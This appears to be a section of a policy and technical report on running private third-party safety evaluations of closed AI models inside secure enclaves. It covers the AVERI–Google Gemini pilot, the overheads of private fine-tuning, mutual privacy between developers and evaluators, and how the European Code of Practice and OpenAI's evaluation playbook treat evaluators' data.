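*Double Blind Evals* describes a test that was, as far as its organizers know, the first to combine one organization's secret weights with another's secret benchmark. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the evaluation. The prompts came from a reserve portion of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.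 The enclave ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and graded them itself. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test of the same model with its own private prompts.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the pilot. Gemini relied on proprietary code that Google's engineers couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect everything that handled its prompts. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

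Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud company and part of the verification process. AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves, that a cloud company has little reason to help someone spy on its customers. The pilot shows that a proprietary model can run in an enclave alongside someone else's test, but it offered only a weak guarantee against a dishonest Google. Running the same software on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would strengthen that guarantee.

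The organizers found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Another inconvenience, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time.

Even an enclave that can't be used for training would help the evaluator with 600 items. The evaluator could use it to check a later model for a leak without showing the provider the 200 withheld questions. The evaluator could also tune a model on disposable items through the ordinary service, then ask the developer to load the tuned version into an enclave for the real test. This would hide the test set but not the elicitation set, and would need no technology beyond what the Gemini pilot used.

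### What private fine-tuning would add

There is no known public case of an outside evaluator training a closed model inside an enclave. Some research addresses parts of the problem, such as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers auditable fine-tuning and inference for proprietary models. Auditing could show an evaluator that the developer had trained the model as agreed, but it would not by itself hide the training data from the developer.

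Training would require a larger enclave because the gradients and optimiser state, which carry information about both the weights and the evaluator's items, also have to stay inside. At an estimated 16 bytes per parameter, fully training a 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, compared with two for answering questions.

Using several GPUs is slow because data has to leave one protected chip to reach another. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard method in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, trains on different examples and combines its gradients with the others'. The GPUs pass the gradients around a ring. Each one encrypts what it sends, then decrypts what it receives and checks it for tampering. With $n$ GPUs this takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, so two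 GPUs need 2 rounds and four need 6.

With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without the protection. For GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, it took 41.6 times as long, mainly because the software sent gradients in many small pieces and each piece had to be encrypted and checked separately. With larger pieces, GPT-2-XL took 3.03 times as long, so a run that takes two hours without the protection would take about six.

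These figures are only a rough guide for evaluators. GPT-2-XL is tiny by current standards, and a model too big for one GPU has to be split across several, which involves kinds of traffic that Lee and colleagues didn't measure. But training only a small set of added weights would produce far smaller gradients to encrypt, and could let some models fit on a single GPU. A first trial of private fine-tuning would probably use this method.

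The two sides would also have to agree on who keeps the tuned weights. The developer may be able to recover some of the evaluator's test items if it keeps them, but letting the evaluator take them would give it a copy of the developer's most valuable property. The simplest solution is to test the model in the same enclave and then destroy the weights, but nobody could later repeat the test on that exact model. The two sides could instead store an encrypted copy that opens only with both their keys.

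Finally, training goes wrong more often than testing does, and privacy makes the causes harder to find. When a tuned model scores badly, an engineer normally looks at the examples, the settings and the model's replies. In an enclave, the developer's engineers can't see the examples and the evaluator can't see all the code. The evaluator could practise on an open-weight model first, and the enclave could release training statistics that both sides had approved. But if the run still failed, the evaluator might not know whether the model was weak or the training program was broken. Training code is also likely to contain more trade secrets than the code used to run a finished model, so the difficulty AVERI accepted in the Gemini pilot could be worse.

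### Should a provider accept data it can't see?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation works properly only with mutual privacy, which means that the developer and the evaluator can each protect what they need to keep secret. Without it, developers refuse deep access to protect their weights, and evaluators hold back their best tests to avoid leaks. Bucknall and colleagues find that most technical proposals protect only the developer. One would require the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code. Others assume that the developer can see the whole audit, even though they use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

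Some developers argue that they could help evaluators more if they knew more about the evaluation. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have made the audit more successful if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they answer that a developer can share that knowledge with the evaluator without seeing the test. The evaluator might have to rediscover a few things, which they consider a reasonable trade-off for independence.

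The harder objection is that hidden training data might be an attempt at misuse, and the provider can't screen the file without reading it. The two sides could agree on a program that screens the file inside the enclave and reports only whether it passed. The program would have to check that the file fits an agreed scope, for example that it has no more than 200 items and that all of them concern virology, because an ordinary misuse filter would reject the items that a dangerous-capability test needs. A determined evaluator could still disguise harmful data to pass this check. To deter this, the evaluator could be required to give the provider a hash of the file before training, so that a neutral reviewer could later open the file and confirm that it was the one the enclave had used.

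Limiting what leaves the enclave gives stronger protection. Misusing a tuned model requires access to the model or its answers, so there is little to misuse if the enclave releases only a total score and then destroys the weights. A strict limit on the amount of data released would also stop an evaluator from smuggling out the original weights, since two hundred replies of 1,000 tokens come to less than a megabyte, while a model of eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. However, evaluators usually need to read the replies to find refusals and marking errors, as AVERI did, and replies to hazardous questions can be hazardous too.

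The provider can also vet customers instead of their data. OpenAI already gives some biology and cybersecurity testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards. A tester with that access could misuse the model without any fine-tuning, so letting them train on hidden data in an enclave, with limits on what leaves it, would add fairly little risk. The objection is much stronger against offering private fine-tuning to any paying customer.

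### What the European code and OpenAI's playbook cover

The safety and security chapter of the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) bars companies that sign it from undermining outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' express permission. A developer would therefore seem to need that permission to keep an evaluator's prompts in its ordinary 30-day logs.

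It is less clear whether the rule covers fine-tuning uploads. The code names fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities, and the same appendix governs outside evaluations, so an evaluator could argue that a tuning job is part of the protected work. A developer could answer that a training file is not an input from a "test run". The developer must store and process a file to train on it, so an evaluator that orders a tuning job must give at least some permission. It would be safer to put that permission in writing, limit it to the job and say when it ends.

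The code also gives "preventing use of test data in training", for example by respecting canary strings, as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. This supports an evaluator's case against a developer that trains later models on the evaluator's test items, though the passage is part of a definition and not a separate ban.

The storage rule protects the independent evaluators that take part in a developer's formal risk assessment. An organization that only buys a fine-tuning service probably can't rely on it, nor can one that tunes the model through a cloud company that hasn't signed.

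Another part of the code may help evaluators indirectly by requiring signatories to use enclaves "as appropriate" to protect unreleased weights while a model is running. A developer that builds enclaves for its own security would have less work left before it could let an evaluator use them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The playbook doesn't cover how OpenAI stores or uses evaluators' data, or what happens to files they upload for fine-tuning. An evaluator that writes new tasks still has to settle in its own contract what OpenAI may do with them.
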